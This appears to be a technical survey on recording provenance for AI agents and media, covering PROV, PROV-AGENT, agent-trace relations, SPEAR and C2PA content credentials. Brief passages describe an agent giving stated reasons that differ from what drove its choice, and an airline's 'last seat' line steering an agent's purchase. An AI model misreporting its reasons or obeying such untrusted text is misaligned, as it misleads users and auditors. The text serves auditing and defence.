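Now suppose B's agent made the booking at 15:30. The rules require every use of an entity to come before its expiry, but a validator would not reject the record. Cheney and colleagues exclude recorded times from these checks because clocks differ between systems. The validator therefore infers that the use came first and finds no contradiction. An application may flag the suspicious times, but the standard doesn't require it to.

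### Approvals, refusals and failed attempts

PROV has no term for approval either. In one of Moreau and Missier's examples, an approval document ends an editing activity, but "approval document" is only a label that the recorder chose. A validator would give the same result for any other kind of document in that position.

Other designs add approval information to PROV. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which concerns how organisations decide who may decide what, uses wasDerivedFrom to link each version of a policy to the one before it. An auditor can follow these links back to see which version authorized the current one and who approved the change, though the approval information comes from the framework rather than from PROV.

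Refusals and failures are harder to express, because PROV mostly describes what happened and has few ways to record that something did not happen. If C's system had rejected a first booking attempt, a recorder could describe the attempt as an activity and add an attribute for the outcome. Without that attribute, a failed booking would look the same as a successful one whose ticket nobody had recorded.

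The same problem affects the "none" in the approval row of act-2's minimum record. PROV's hyphen usually means that a value exists but is unknown, but in the plan position it can mean either that no plan existed or that the recorder did not identify one. An investigator therefore cannot tell "none" from "unknown" from that hyphen alone.

One possible workaround is for the recorder to state that the collection of approvals for the booking was empty. PROV has a special type for a collection with no members, and a validator rejects any record that puts something in it. Other companies would understand that statement only if they had agreed on what the collection meant.

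### Truth and tampering

A PROV validator checks whether a record is consistent. It would reject a record in which the fare list derives from the ticket and the ticket derives from the fare list, because each would have to exist before the other. It would also reject one that uses the same identifier for an entity and an activity. Cheney (2013) connects this validity to consistency in formal logic, where a set of statements is consistent if they could all be true together.

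A record can pass validation and still be false. If B wrote that A's message contained only a route and a date, and A wrote that it contained all three conditions, both records would pass. Each company can put its statements in a named set, called a bundle, and PROV can record who wrote each bundle. But the validator checks each bundle separately, so it would not compare the two accounts.

PROV also has no signatures of its own, so anyone could have written or changed a statement that attributes a record to company B. Evidence that Ana granted the authority, or that B wrote the record, has to come from outside PROV, for example from a signed token or a signature on the file. Adding a signature takes some care, because an ordinary signature covers the exact text. If a program reorders the statements, the signature fails even though the record still means the same thing.

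## Extending PROV to language-model agents

PROV has no terms for prompts or model replies, so developers who want to record these have to invent their own, which other developers' software may not understand. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common set of terms, designed for scientific computations in which AI agents make some of the decisions.

Some agent software already logs prompts and replies, but usually apart from the records of the surrounding computation. A scientist can read a model's reply there but can't trace which results it affected. PROV-AGENT puts both kinds of record in one graph. (PROV-AGENT is the name of the whole scheme, not a kind of PROV agent.)

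### The classes of PROV-AGENT

Each new class is a special case of an entity, an activity or a PROV agent. The main ones would apply to Ana's booking as follows.

| Class | Type in PROV | What it represents | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | PROV agent | An AI agent | B's agent |
| AgentTool | Activity | One execution of a tool | The booking |
| AIModelInvocation | Activity | One call to a model | The model reads the fares and picks one |
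| Prompt | Entity | What the model received | A's message and the fare list |
| ResponseData | Entity | What the model returned | "Book the business fare" |
| AIModel | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings | The model that B uses |
| Task | Activity | An ordinary step of the computation | The airline charges B's account |
| DomainData | Entity | Data that the steps use and produce | The fare list and the ticket |

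Ordinary PROV relations link them. The booking wasAssociatedWith B's agent and wasInformedBy the model invocation. The invocation used the prompt and the model and generated the reply, which wasAttributedTo B's agent.

These records are linked to the rest of the workflow by the data that each step uses and produces. For example, an ordinary task produces a fare list, a tool execution uses the list and produces a decision, and a later task uses the decision. A program can therefore trace a final result back through the agent's prompt to the original data without treating the agent's steps as a special case.

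Tasks belong to workflows and campaigns, and PROV-AGENT associates each campaign with a person or an organisation. That would identify whose project it was, but not who authorised an agent to act. The *Data Schemas* documentation for Flowcept, the software that implements PROV-AGENT, lists five PROV relations among its building blocks, but not actedOnBehalfOf. Since PROV-AGENT extends PROV, a recorder could add delegation links, but they would have the same weaknesses as in plain PROV.

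The review *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) notes another limit, that PROV-AGENT mainly suits agents built on large general-purpose models, although classifiers and other models that take no prompts can also steer a computation. An airline's pricing model might be one example.

### How Flowcept captures a run

Flowcept is open-source software that records provenance while a workflow runs. To capture an agent's steps, a developer makes two small changes to the code. In a simplified version of B's software, the changes might look like this.

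```
@flowcept_agent_tool
def choose_fare(conditions, fares):
    model = FlowceptLLM(fare_model)
    return model.invoke([conditions, fares])
```

The first line is a decorator, which makes Python run extra code whenever the function below it runs. It records the function's inputs and output as an AgentTool execution and links them to the agent. FlowceptLLM wraps the model. It passes each prompt to the model's provider and saves the prompt and reply, along with the model's name and settings. If the tool relied on the reply, Flowcept adds the wasInformedBy link.

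The workflow's programs send these records to a central service in batches to interfere less with the computation. Flowcept saves everything as two types of record, one for workflows and one for tasks, to keep storage simple. The agent appears as an identifier in a field, and prompts and replies go into the fields for what a task used and generated.

The first implementation recorded only the agent's identifier and name. PROV-AGENT also allows for the versions of the model and its tools.

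The decorator and the wrapper both run inside the agent's software, so a tool the developer forgot to decorate would leave no AgentTool record. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an AI research assistant, argues for observing and recording the run from outside the agent. *AgentTrails* (2026) instead reconstructs provenance from existing logs of many runs. This could help in a dispute like Ana's, where nobody planned for an investigation, but such logs often don't state explicitly how the steps depend on each other.

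### The 3D-printing test

Souza and colleagues tried PROV-AGENT on a workflow for printing metal parts at Oak Ridge. As the printer builds a part, sensors collect data on each layer. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effects of possible decisions for the next layers, and another program scores them. An AI agent then asks GPT-4o to choose one, taking earlier decisions into account, so one wrong choice could affect every later layer.

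The test was partly simulated because the live connection between the sensors and the physics model was still under development. The researchers instead ran their queries, which they group into five kinds, on a distributed workflow that imitated the planned one.

| Question | How a program finds the answer |
|---|---|
| What led to this decision? | Goes back through the scores and the physics model to the sensor data and the experiment's settings |
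| What did the agent choose at layer 2, from which options, and why? | Finds the scores and the model's reply |
| Which prompt and reply lay behind a surprising decision? | Goes from the decision to the tool execution, then to the model invocation |
| How did a decision influence later steps? | Goes forward to the last layer |
| Where did an error start, and where did it spread? | Goes back to the cause and forward to the affected results |

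The test showed that one graph can contain the links needed for all five queries. The researchers didn't measure how much the recording slowed the workflow, what share of events it captured, or whether it helped anyone find an error faster. Somebody also has to notice that a decision looks wrong before running the third query.

The fourth query is less useful in a loop like this one. Each decision uses the previous one, so a search forward from layer 2 returns every later decision, and a print can have thousands of layers. The graph can't show which of those decisions would have changed if the agent had chosen differently at layer 2.

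### Later measurements

In a follow-up study, *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) measured how well a language model can search Flowcept's records. They built an agent that turns a plain-English question into a database query. They wrote 20 test questions with correct queries for comparison, and used GPT and Claude to grade the results from 0 to 1.

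GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 performed best. Both scored 0.97 with GPT as the judge. With Claude as the judge, GPT-4 scored 0.91 and Claude Opus 4 scored 0.94. The scores depended heavily on instructions, and GPT-4 scored 0.06 when given only a basic description of its job and the data format. Rules about which fields to use for which questions helped most. Responses took about two seconds.

The researchers then tested the agent during a chemistry computation on the Frontier supercomputer. Eight of its ten answers were at least partly correct. When a scientist asked how many atoms the original ethanol molecule had, the agent also counted the atoms in all the molecule's fragments and answered 81 instead of 9.

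These questions were about a table of recent tasks. The researchers say that following long causal chains through stored records would take significant additional work, so the scores don't measure how well the agent would answer questions like "where did this error start?"

The follow-up study also gives no figure for the overhead of recording. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (2026) reports that capturing every agent decision, model exchange and computing job on a plant-research platform added less than 1% to the running time. The percentage could be higher for an agent that makes many quick calls, because recording would take up a larger share of a shorter run.

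### Nine relations

PROV-AGENT adds new classes to PROV but keeps its relations. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that agents need new relations as well. The survey derives nine relations from 71 works on tracing what agents do and why. PROV already has three of these, has weaker forms of four, and lacks the other two.

| Relation | In PROV? | Meaning | How to establish it |
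|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | A step received an item | From the log |
| Generate | Yes | A step produced an item | From the log |
| Derive | Yes | One item's content is a transformation of another's | By comparing the contents, or from the agent's own report |
| Depend-on | Weaker, as used | The step would have gone differently without the item | By rerunning the step or tracking the flow of information |
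| Trigger | Weaker, as wasInformedBy | The step would not have happened at all without this cause | By rerunning, or from the log if software starts the step automatically |
| Update | Weaker, as wasRevisionOf | A new version replaces an old one in the same place | From the log, or by matching versions |
| Invalidate | Weaker, as wasInvalidatedBy | New evidence means that an item can no longer justify anything, though its record remains | By judgement |
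| Support | No | One item gives good reason to accept a claim or take an action | By judgement |
| Contradict | No | Two items cannot both be true | By judgement |

PROV has no equivalent of the last two because its relations describe how things came about. Judging whether a fare description supports a claim requires comparing their contents, which PROV doesn't do.

### Influencing a decision and supporting it

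Suppose the airline's reply to the fare search contains the line "Only 1 seat left at this price!" and B's agent books immediately. B later reruns the step without that line, and the agent stops to ask about the price. If repeated reruns give the same result, the line triggered the purchase. But it did not support the purchase, because it gives no reason to think the ticket met Ana's conditions. The same reply listed the fare as non-refundable, which contradicts any claim that the ticket met them.

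Support can also exist without influence. The airline's published fare rules might support Ana's complaint even if no agent ever read them.

PROV would record only that the booking used the reply. A reader could easily mistake this for a justification, especially if the agent cited the reply as its source. Wang and colleagues would record use and a trigger but no support, which would show that the reply drove the agent's decision without justifying it.

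Deriving a message from a source doesn't guarantee that the source supports it either. If B's agent read "changes cost 90 euros" in the fare rules and told Ana that changes were free, its message would derive from the rules but contradict them.

A more detailed log won't reveal dependence, which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, or support, which someone has to judge by reading the texts. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies log each step and spend the rest of the budget on ways to replay runs and on clear rules for judging support. They also want each link labelled as coming from the software, a later judgement or the agent's own report, which they consider the weakest source.

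Only some steps can be replayed safely. B can rerun the model's choice of fare with a saved copy of the airline's reply, but it shouldn't rerun the purchase, because that could buy a second ticket.

### Recording the agent's reasons

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes that the agent write down its reasons as it works, in an Agent Execution Record with three fields for every step: why the agent chose the action, what it concluded from the result, and how that changed its plan. The record also contains each version of the plan and the explanations that the agent rejected.

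The paper's main example is an agent that investigates a database failure. The agent first confirms that the database's network name leads to the right addresses. It then checks the programs that accept connections on each machine and finds one missing on the third. The agent writes that this explains the failed connections but not the underlying cause, and it makes a new plan to investigate that machine. The eventual diagnosis is that the machine ran out of memory.

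An ordinary log would contain the same checks and results, but not the agent's reasons for them. Two agents might make identical tool calls, one checking those programs as part of a systematic search and the other because it recognised an error code. If reasons were recorded in fixed fields, a company could compare thousands of runs, for example to see how often its agent abandons its first plan.

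Fixed fields make stated reasons easier to compare, but not more truthful. The agent fills in the fields itself, and the paper acknowledges that the agent may produce a coherent story that doesn't match how it reached the decision. For example, B's agent could write that it chose business class because no economy seats were left, when the line about the last seat had prompted the purchase. The paper also uses the same problem as an argument against extracting reasons from old logs.

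The paper replies that doctors' case notes are also self-reported and still useful for audits, and that some stated reasons can be tested against actions. For example, an agent that says it wants to rule out a network problem should then run a network check. The proposed system independently records tool calls, commands and file changes and compares them with the agent's account to detect false reports of actions. This would catch an agent that reported a search in Montreal but had sent "Ashburn" as the region.

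The comparison verifies what the agent did but not why, so an agent could report every call accurately and still give a false reason for making it. The paper describes a plan to have experts rate the stated reasons for 50 steps, but reports no results yet.

A stated reason is still useful as a clue. In Ana's case, an investigator could test the agent's explanation by adding a suitable economy fare to the saved reply and rerunning the choice. If the agent still picked business class, its explanation would be doubtful.

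### Blocked actions and policies

Wang and colleagues leave two possible relations for later, one linking an action to the policy that permitted it and one expressing responsibility when agents delegate to each other. Both are needed for a case like Ana's, but the works they reviewed express them only indirectly.

Aryan and Ekaputra's *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* addresses part of the first problem. Their system, SPEAR, runs a coding agent according to an explicit process diagram and records each action in PROV's linked-data form. It adds fields for whether the action succeeded, failed or was blocked, and for the policy behind a refusal. In their example, the agent runs tests and then tries a shell command. The record marks the command as "blocked", gives the reason "no network commands" and identifies the policy by number.

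These fields record refusals and failed attempts, which are a gap in PROV. If B had a policy against purchases over 300 euros, a similar record could show that the policy had blocked an attempt by B's agent to buy the 1,140-euro ticket. SPEAR also records who gave or refused approval for risky actions.

Developers can query SPEAR about why something happened, why an action was blocked, and what else a change affected. The last answer is an estimate because SPEAR only looks for other actions that used the same file.

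SPEAR connects each action to the one before it with wasInformedBy and treats the result as a causal chain. In the example, the blocked command therefore appears to result from the tests, but the record includes nothing that passed between them. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out a relation for one step following another, because order alone doesn't show dependence. SPEAR's example also associates each action with the run as a whole, so these associations don't identify a responsible person or company.

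Aryan and Ekaputra tested SPEAR on one small task, repairing a Python project with failing tests. All 15 runs succeeded, and typical queries took between 13 and 31 milliseconds. They have not yet tested whether the explanations are accurate or whether they help developers more than ordinary logs do.

### No benchmark for the whole chain

PROV-AGENT, the Agent Execution Record and SPEAR each come with their own example, so it is hard to tell which approach works best. A shared benchmark could help, but Wang and colleagues found none that covers the complete chain from evidence and tool replies, through the agent's memory and intermediate claims, to its answers, their outside effects and any repairs. Their catalogue has 25 entries, ranging from tests of citations to tests of resistance to prompt injection.

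Each benchmark provides correct answers for at most one of the nine relations. Citation tests cover support, for example, and some security tests cover the influence of untrusted text on an action. No benchmark scores how well an agent repairs a mistake, such as by cancelling a wrong booking.

The catalogue is not exhaustive. Wang and colleagues started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, and no independent second person checked their ratings.

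They think more tasks of the current kind would not close the gap. Researchers would need to publish runs that others can replay, with correct labels for the links between steps. Even experts may disagree about those labels, for instance about whether a document the agent read but did not need counts as a dependency. A benchmark might therefore have to accept several graphs of the same run as correct.

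## C2PA: signed histories attached to files

Unlike PROV, the C2PA format protects its records with signatures. Each program that creates or edits a media file can attach a manifest, a signed bundle of statements about the file. These manifests are publicly called Content Credentials, which is also the title of the document that contains C2PA's rules. Version 2.3 of *Content Credentials* dates from January 2026, and version 2.4 followed in April.

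Suppose booking agency B advertises a hotel with a photograph of its pool. A photographer took the picture with a camera that supports C2PA and cropped it in an editing program. The hotel then used an AI tool to paint over a crane in the background. The file now contains three manifests.

| Signer | Actions | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Created the picture by digital capture | None |
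| Editing program | Opened the picture and cropped it | The original, with the camera's manifest |
| AI tool | Opened the picture and replaced part of the background with generated content | The cropped version, with both earlier manifests |

### Inside a manifest

A manifest consists of assertions, a C2PA claim and a signature. Assertions are statements about the file, such as the camera's model, a small preview image or a list of edits. The C2PA claim lists the assertions with a hash of each. The program signs only the C2PA claim, but this protects the assertions too, because changing one would change its hash. A simplified C2PA claim from the AI tool might look like this.

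```
program:    ImageTool 4.1
created:    binding to the file     hash 7c1e...
            actions                 hash 09ab...
            ingredient              hash e4f2...
gathered:   caption                 hash 51d0...
```

The signer is responsible for the "created" assertions. C2PA does not attribute "gathered" assertions to the signer; these come from elsewhere, such as a person who types a caption. If that caption reads "View in May 2026", a valid signature shows that the words haven't changed since signing, but the signer doesn't vouch for the date.

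A hard binding is a hash that ties the manifest to this exact picture. The manifest normally sits inside the file, so the program has to leave the manifest's own bytes out of the hash. It may also leave out other parts, such as ordinary photo metadata. A soft binding is a looser link, either a fingerprint computed from the picture's content or an invisible watermark in its pixels. It can match a resized copy, but a fingerprint can also match a near-duplicate. C2PA does not accept a soft binding in place of a hard one.

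### Actions, ingredients and redaction

C2PA's implementation guidance requires every standard manifest to record whether the program created the file or opened an existing one. A program that creates content must also give the content's digital source type, such as a camera capture or the output of an AI model. Further actions describe edits such as cropping.

Version 2.3 recommends that each list of actions indicate whether it is complete. This could help with omissions like the unlogged fourth email in Zhao and colleagues' example, but that indication comes from the same program that wrote the list.

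An ingredient is an existing file used to make a new one. When the editing program opened the pool photograph, it validated the camera's manifest and copied it into the new file. It then recorded the manifest's hash and the validation result in an ingredient assertion. The AI tool later did the same with the cropped version. In PROV's terms, each version of the picture is an entity, each edit is an activity, and each program is an agent.

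A program can use an update manifest to add information without changing the picture. For example, a camera with no internet connection can't obtain a time-stamp, which is an outside service's signed evidence of when a signature existed. The photographer's computer can add one later in an update manifest. This kind of manifest has no hard binding of its own and refers to exactly one earlier manifest. It may record only a few actions, such as publishing the file or editing its metadata, because any others would imply that the picture had changed.

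Redaction removes an assertion from an earlier manifest. If the photographer deletes the camera's location before sending the picture to the hotel, the editing program removes the location assertion and lists the removal in its own C2PA claim. The camera's signature remains valid because it covers the camera's C2PA claim, which still contains the hash of the removed assertion. A reader can see what type of information is gone and judge whether the removal was acceptable.

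C2PA allows a program to add random data before hashing, which makes short redacted values harder to guess. Nobody may redact the list of actions or the hard binding, because a reader needs them to understand the file's history and check its integrity.

### Checking the pool photograph

A validator is a program that checks manifests. It first looks for them inside the file. If there are none, it looks at a web address or other location where they may be stored. The last manifest in the file, here the AI tool's, is the active one. The validator then makes the following checks, not necessarily in this order.

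| Check | What the validator does | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Tests the AI tool's signature with the public key in its certificate | The C2PA claim has not changed since the holder of the private key signed it |
| Certificate | Traces the certificate to an issuer on a trust list | An accepted issuer vouches for the signer |
| Time | Tests the time-stamp, if there is one | The signature existed by that time, while the certificate was in force |
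| Revocation | May ask the issuer whether it has withdrawn the certificate | The certificate was still good at the time of signing |
| Assertions | Hashes each assertion and compares the result with the C2PA claim | Nobody has changed, added or removed a statement, apart from declared redactions |
| Ingredients | Checks the two earlier manifests and their hashes | They are the histories that the later programs received |
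| File | Hashes the picture and compares the result with the active manifest's hard binding | The covered parts of the file have not changed since the AI tool signed |

The file check applies only to the active manifest. The camera's manifest also contains a hash, but it is a hash of the original photograph, which is no longer in the file. So the validator can confirm that the camera signed some picture and that the editing program recorded it as the starting point, but it can't compare the two versions to see whether cropping was the only change. To learn that, a viewer has to rely on the editing program's list of actions or find someone who kept the original.

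C2PA distinguishes between well-formed, valid and trusted manifests. Each level includes the requirements of the one before, and only a trusted manifest needs a signer that the validator accepts based on its lists. An application that displays information from an invalid manifest must include a warning and make clear that the signer isn't responsible for that information.

None of these checks tests whether an assertion is true. For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene. According to *Content Credentials*, the format shows only that assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and have not been tampered with. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the event in the picture occurred.

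### Who signs, and who vouches for the signer

The signer is normally a program or device, not the photographer. An editing program can record that it cropped a picture, but it can't verify who was using it unless that person proves their identity. Version 2.0 of the specification, released in January 2024, removed the fields for identified people and introduced a default trust list for hardware and software.

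The C2PA Trust List contains the trust anchors of companies that issue certificates for such products. A second list covers time-stamping services. Validators have to include both lists and should let users add other trust anchors. A user can also keep a private "address book" of individual signers. Whether a signer is trusted therefore depends on which lists the validator uses. For example, a newspaper's software might trust a photo agency's certificate that an ordinary reader's software doesn't recognize.

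Without a time-stamp, a manifest stops being valid when the signing certificate expires. To get a time-stamp, the signing program sends a hash based on its signature to a time-stamping service, which returns a signed statement containing that hash and the time. Years later, a validator can still confirm that the signature existed while the certificate was in force. The time-stamp does not show when the camera took the picture.

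A program can add a person or organisation by using the identity assertion from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines it as a way for someone to prove control of a digital identity and document their role in the file's history. For the pool photograph, the camera or editing program would sign the C2PA claim, and the photographer's credential would sign the identity assertion. The identity assertion refers to the hard binding and other chosen assertions by their hashes, so nobody can move the photographer's name to a different picture unnoticed.

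The strength of that identity depends on the credential. C2PA's security guidance notes that the core specification no longer defines how to express identity, so the security of identity information depends on the identity specification its creator chose. An identity assertion shows that someone with the named person's credential took responsibility for the listed statements, but it can't show that the named person held the camera.

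### Two promises and five goals

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether C2PA meets its stated security goals. The team, which included researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and the US National Security Agency, found only two such goals in the specification and added three that they consider essential for any system of this kind.

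| Goal | Promised by C2PA? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Yes | Validators detect tampering with the manifest |
| Weak file integrity | Yes | Validators detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers |
| Time-stamp agreement | No | The signing program and the validator agree on the time-stamp |
| Validator consistency | No | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same result |
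| Strong file integrity | No | Validators detect any change to the file, including its ordinary metadata |

The researchers conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five. They consider the underlying cryptography sound and trace the failures to how the specifications and products use it.

Their broadest objection is that C2PA doesn't require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked. An issuer can revoke a certificate if its signing key leaks. In one case, someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator from C2PA's conformance programme still accepted the signature and another rejected it, but neither reported the revocation.

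C2PA made it optional for validators to check with the issuer whether a certificate has been revoked, to protect privacy, since the query reveals which signer's work someone is viewing. A validator could instead download the issuer's whole list of revoked certificates, but C2PA forbids such lists because they can be large and slow to fetch. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the lists offer much better privacy.

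The time-stamp covers the signature, but the program obtains the time-stamp after signing, so nothing in the signed data refers to it. The researchers' formal analysis, a mathematical check of the protocol's possible runs, showed that someone could replace the time-stamp without invalidating the signature. The researchers recommend including evidence of the time in the signed data.

They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location and did not detect the change. The phone had left the location out of the hash, partly so that users could remove it later. Under C2PA's rules, the signer isn't responsible for ordinary metadata such as location, even when the hash covers it. A viewer who sees a location next to a valid signature is unlikely to know that the signer isn't responsible for it.

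Another image, from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State, passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

Exploiting the revocation problem requires a compromised or misused signing key, and ordinary changes to a signed assertion would still fail the hash check. But a viewer usually can't tell whether a key has leaked. C2PA's conformance programme offers limited reassurance because it relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine their source code. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

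Golaszewski and colleagues based their full analysis on version 2.2 of the specification. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 incorporate some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns. C2PA had posted no reply on its news page by 31 July 2026.

### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

Some AI image generators add an invisible watermark marking the picture as synthetic. A manifest and a watermark could reinforce each other, but validators for one normally ignore the other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that an image can have a manifest describing only human editing and a watermark identifying it as AI-generated, with both passing their own checks.

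This can happen without anyone breaking a signature if the manifest omits the picture's AI origin. The researchers argue that the specification permits this omission. C2PA's guidance requires a program that creates content to state a source type, but an editing program that opens a picture without a manifest may have no record of where the picture came from. The validator can then report the ingredient's origin as unknown, which is a less obvious warning than "made with AI".

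Nemecek and colleagues propose checking an image's manifest and watermark together. They made 500 AI-generated images and prepared seven versions of each, with different combinations of manifests, watermarks and processing. Their joint check classified all 3,500 versions correctly. All the images came from one generator and used one kind of watermark, so the result shows the comparison is feasible but doesn't establish that it would be perfect on the open web. The team signed its manifests with its own certificates, so an ordinary validator might mark the manifests as valid but not trusted.

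If a file's manifest and watermark contradict each other, something is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show what. The manifest may have left out the AI tool, or someone may have copied a watermark onto a real photograph. Earlier research has shown that such copying is possible with some watermarking tools. Agreement between the manifest and watermark can also mislead if both depend on the same company's software.

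### Uploads and screenshots

A manifest inside a file survives only if every program that handles the file preserves it. C2PA says its format does not protect against complete removal of the manifests. A screenshot also loses the manifest, because it copies only the visible picture into a new file. Recompressing the image breaks the hard binding, even if the two versions look identical.

The software engineer Goedecke reports that sending an image through Facebook's messaging service strips out its manifest. This is one person's test of one service, and evidence about other platforms is also patchy. Goedecke points out that manifests add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, a significant cost for a company that stores billions of images. Platforms such as TikTok, which joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, could preserve manifests, but they would have to adapt the software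 that resizes and compresses uploads.

Jia and colleagues propose measuring the problem by a signal's durability, the probability that it survives the changes files usually undergo on a particular route. If 90 out of 100 manifests remained readable after typical uploads to a platform, their durability on that route would be 0.9. A single figure for the whole web would mean little, because one platform might preserve almost every manifest and another almost none.

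Nemecek and colleagues' test included a simulated screenshot, which shrank, compressed and enlarged each image. The watermark survived well enough for the joint check to remain correct. But the researchers attached the manifests after this processing, so the test doesn't measure whether manifests survive screenshots.

A soft binding, such as a watermark or fingerprint, can sometimes restore a lost manifest. If the hotel's AI tool stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository, a validator could use the soft binding to look it up from a screenshot. The recovered manifest would describe the picture the AI tool signed, but its hard binding wouldn't match the screenshot. The viewer would have to judge whether the two pictures were close enough, since a later edit could have put the crane back.

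A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence of anything. But Kaye and Dixon warn in their World Privacy Forum report, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025), that people may trust a picture less because it has no manifest. That would disadvantage people whose cameras don't support C2PA and those who remove manifests for safety.

### Privacy

Kaye and Dixon also object that a manifest can carry a creator's name and location along with the picture, and that the format can connect to wider identity systems. The human rights group WITNESS supports provenance technology but shares some of these concerns. In July 2026, its *Trustworthy by Design* announced a report on seven scenarios in which C2PA could help someone identify or monitor creators.

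Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a scenario about a documentary filmmaker. Her editing software asks for her name, email address and country during installation. By default, it uses the CAWG identity assertion to add her account details to every file she exports. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but her name is still attached to the file. C2PA doesn't require the identity assertion, and she could have turned it off in the advanced settings, but she had never opened them.

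WITNESS also warns that a creator can be identified without a name. An investigator could compare the times, locations and device details in months of published photographs and work out where one person had been. The specification doesn't prevent governments from requiring a registered identity before publication, which could make the problem worse.

Removing names doesn't solve this. The cryptographer Paquin notes that anonymity is difficult because every manifest needs a certificate-based signature from the program that made it. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compares the WITNESS research with the study by Golaszewski and colleagues. Even when a device uses a new certificate for every photograph, the versions of its editing tools and the order of its edits can link the photographs. Redaction offers little help because C2PA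 doesn't allow anyone to redact the list of actions.

Checking a file can also reveal information about the viewer. A website that checks uploaded files receives the full image, its manifest, the viewer's IP address and the time. McCollum reports that one check running on the viewer's own computer still contacted a server every minute, which could reveal how long an investigator spent on a file.

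McCollum sees some tension between the two studies, because a profile built from years of manifests is less reliable if many of them stop validating within a year. But the times and places in a manifest remain after its certificate expires, and someone tracking a photographer may not need a valid signature to use that information.

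## Using content credentials for what agents produce and do

C2PA works well as a record of the files an agent produces, but it covers only part of what an agent does. A manifest can identify the software that made a file and the material that went into it. However, the manifest has no standard place to record the user's permission, and many of an agent's actions produce no file that could carry a manifest. *AI Identity* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the provenance of an agent (its model, training data and deployer) and the provenance of what the agent produces, and places C2PA in the second category.

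### A report written by an agent

Suppose B's agent buys the ticket and then writes Ana a two-page trip summary as a PDF. B's software could attach a manifest like this simplified example.

```
action:      created at 14:03 by BookingAgent 2.1
source:      generated by an AI model
disclosure:  TravelModel 4, prompt-guided
inputs:      message from A's agent   hash 6b0f...
             fare list from C         hash d27a...
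             ticket.pdf               hash 91c4...  (has C's manifest)
signer:      B's booking software
```

The first line uses C2PA's field for the name and version of the software that performed an action. The field works equally well for an AI agent and a photo editor.

The inputs are recorded as a special type of ingredient, used for material that an AI model or other program used to make the file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper for developers, recommends recording prompts, reference images and model settings this way. The manifest can include the full text of a prompt, but C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data and says developers should get the prompt author's consent. For the trip summary, B would need consent from company A, and arguably from Ana too, because A's message repeats her conditions.

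A manifest can also mark which parts of a document an AI model wrote. In one of C2PA's examples, the label covers paragraphs 3 to 5 of a PDF's first section. If an employee of B wrote the opening of the summary and the agent wrote the rest, Ana could tell the two apart, as long as B's software kept track of the boundary. C2PA allows programs that can't track it to leave it out.

### The AI-disclosure assertion

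The "disclosure" line in the example stands for a separate assertion that the white paper describes. It can contain the model's type, name and web address, a scientific field from a standard list, and the level of human oversight. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) presents this assertion as going well beyond a simple "AI-generated" label.

Only the model's type is required, so a program could comply by recording only "diffusion". The oversight level is also hard to interpret when agents delegate to each other. C2PA's sample value is "prompt_guided", which suggests that a person guided the model with a prompt. But the prompt for Ana's trip summary came from A's agent, and no human at A or B read the result before it reached her.

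A program has to link the assertion to an action on a file or to an ingredient, so B could disclose which model wrote the summary but couldn't issue a disclosure for the purchase. Even a correct oversight level would describe how someone made the document, but Ana wants to know whether anyone approved the fare.

### Microsoft 365

Microsoft already marks AI-written text and files in its office software. It uses three markers, which are meant for software to read and don't change how a document looks (Microsoft, 2026, updated 1 December).

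Files that Microsoft Copilot creates, such as Word documents and PDFs, can carry a C2PA manifest recording that AI generated them. Office also places an identifier inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint files created or edited with AI-enabled features. The third marker is a watermark that the model embeds in its text as it writes, which the model provider's own tools can detect.

The manifest is the most detailed of the three and also the easiest to lose. C2PA doesn't yet support the way people edit Office documents, often with several people working at once, so the manifest may not survive the first change. The Office identifier survives editing within Microsoft 365, but it only indicates that AI assisted with the file or some of its content. If an agent drafts a budget and two colleagues revise it, a later reader may learn only that AI was involved somewhere.

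Microsoft cautions that this information "isn't a record of who wrote each part" or of who is responsible for publishing it. An investigator would ask similar questions about an agent. The markers are meant only to disclose that AI took part.

### What Ana could learn from a signed ticket

Airline C could sign the ticket PDF when it issues it. Ana could then check the following.

| Ana's question | What C's manifest would offer |
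|---|---|
| Is the ticket genuine? | C's signature, and a hash that reveals changes to the covered parts of the file |
| What did the agent buy? | Protection for the ticket's own text: business class, non-refundable, 1,140 euros |
| Which agent bought it, and for whom? | At most the name of B's account, if C adds it |
| What had Ana asked for? | Nothing, because C never received her request |
| What was the agent allowed to buy? | Nothing, because C2PA has no standard assertion for an agent's permissions |
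| What did the agent know at the time? | At most the fares that C sent, if C adds them |
| Did anyone approve the purchase? | Nothing |
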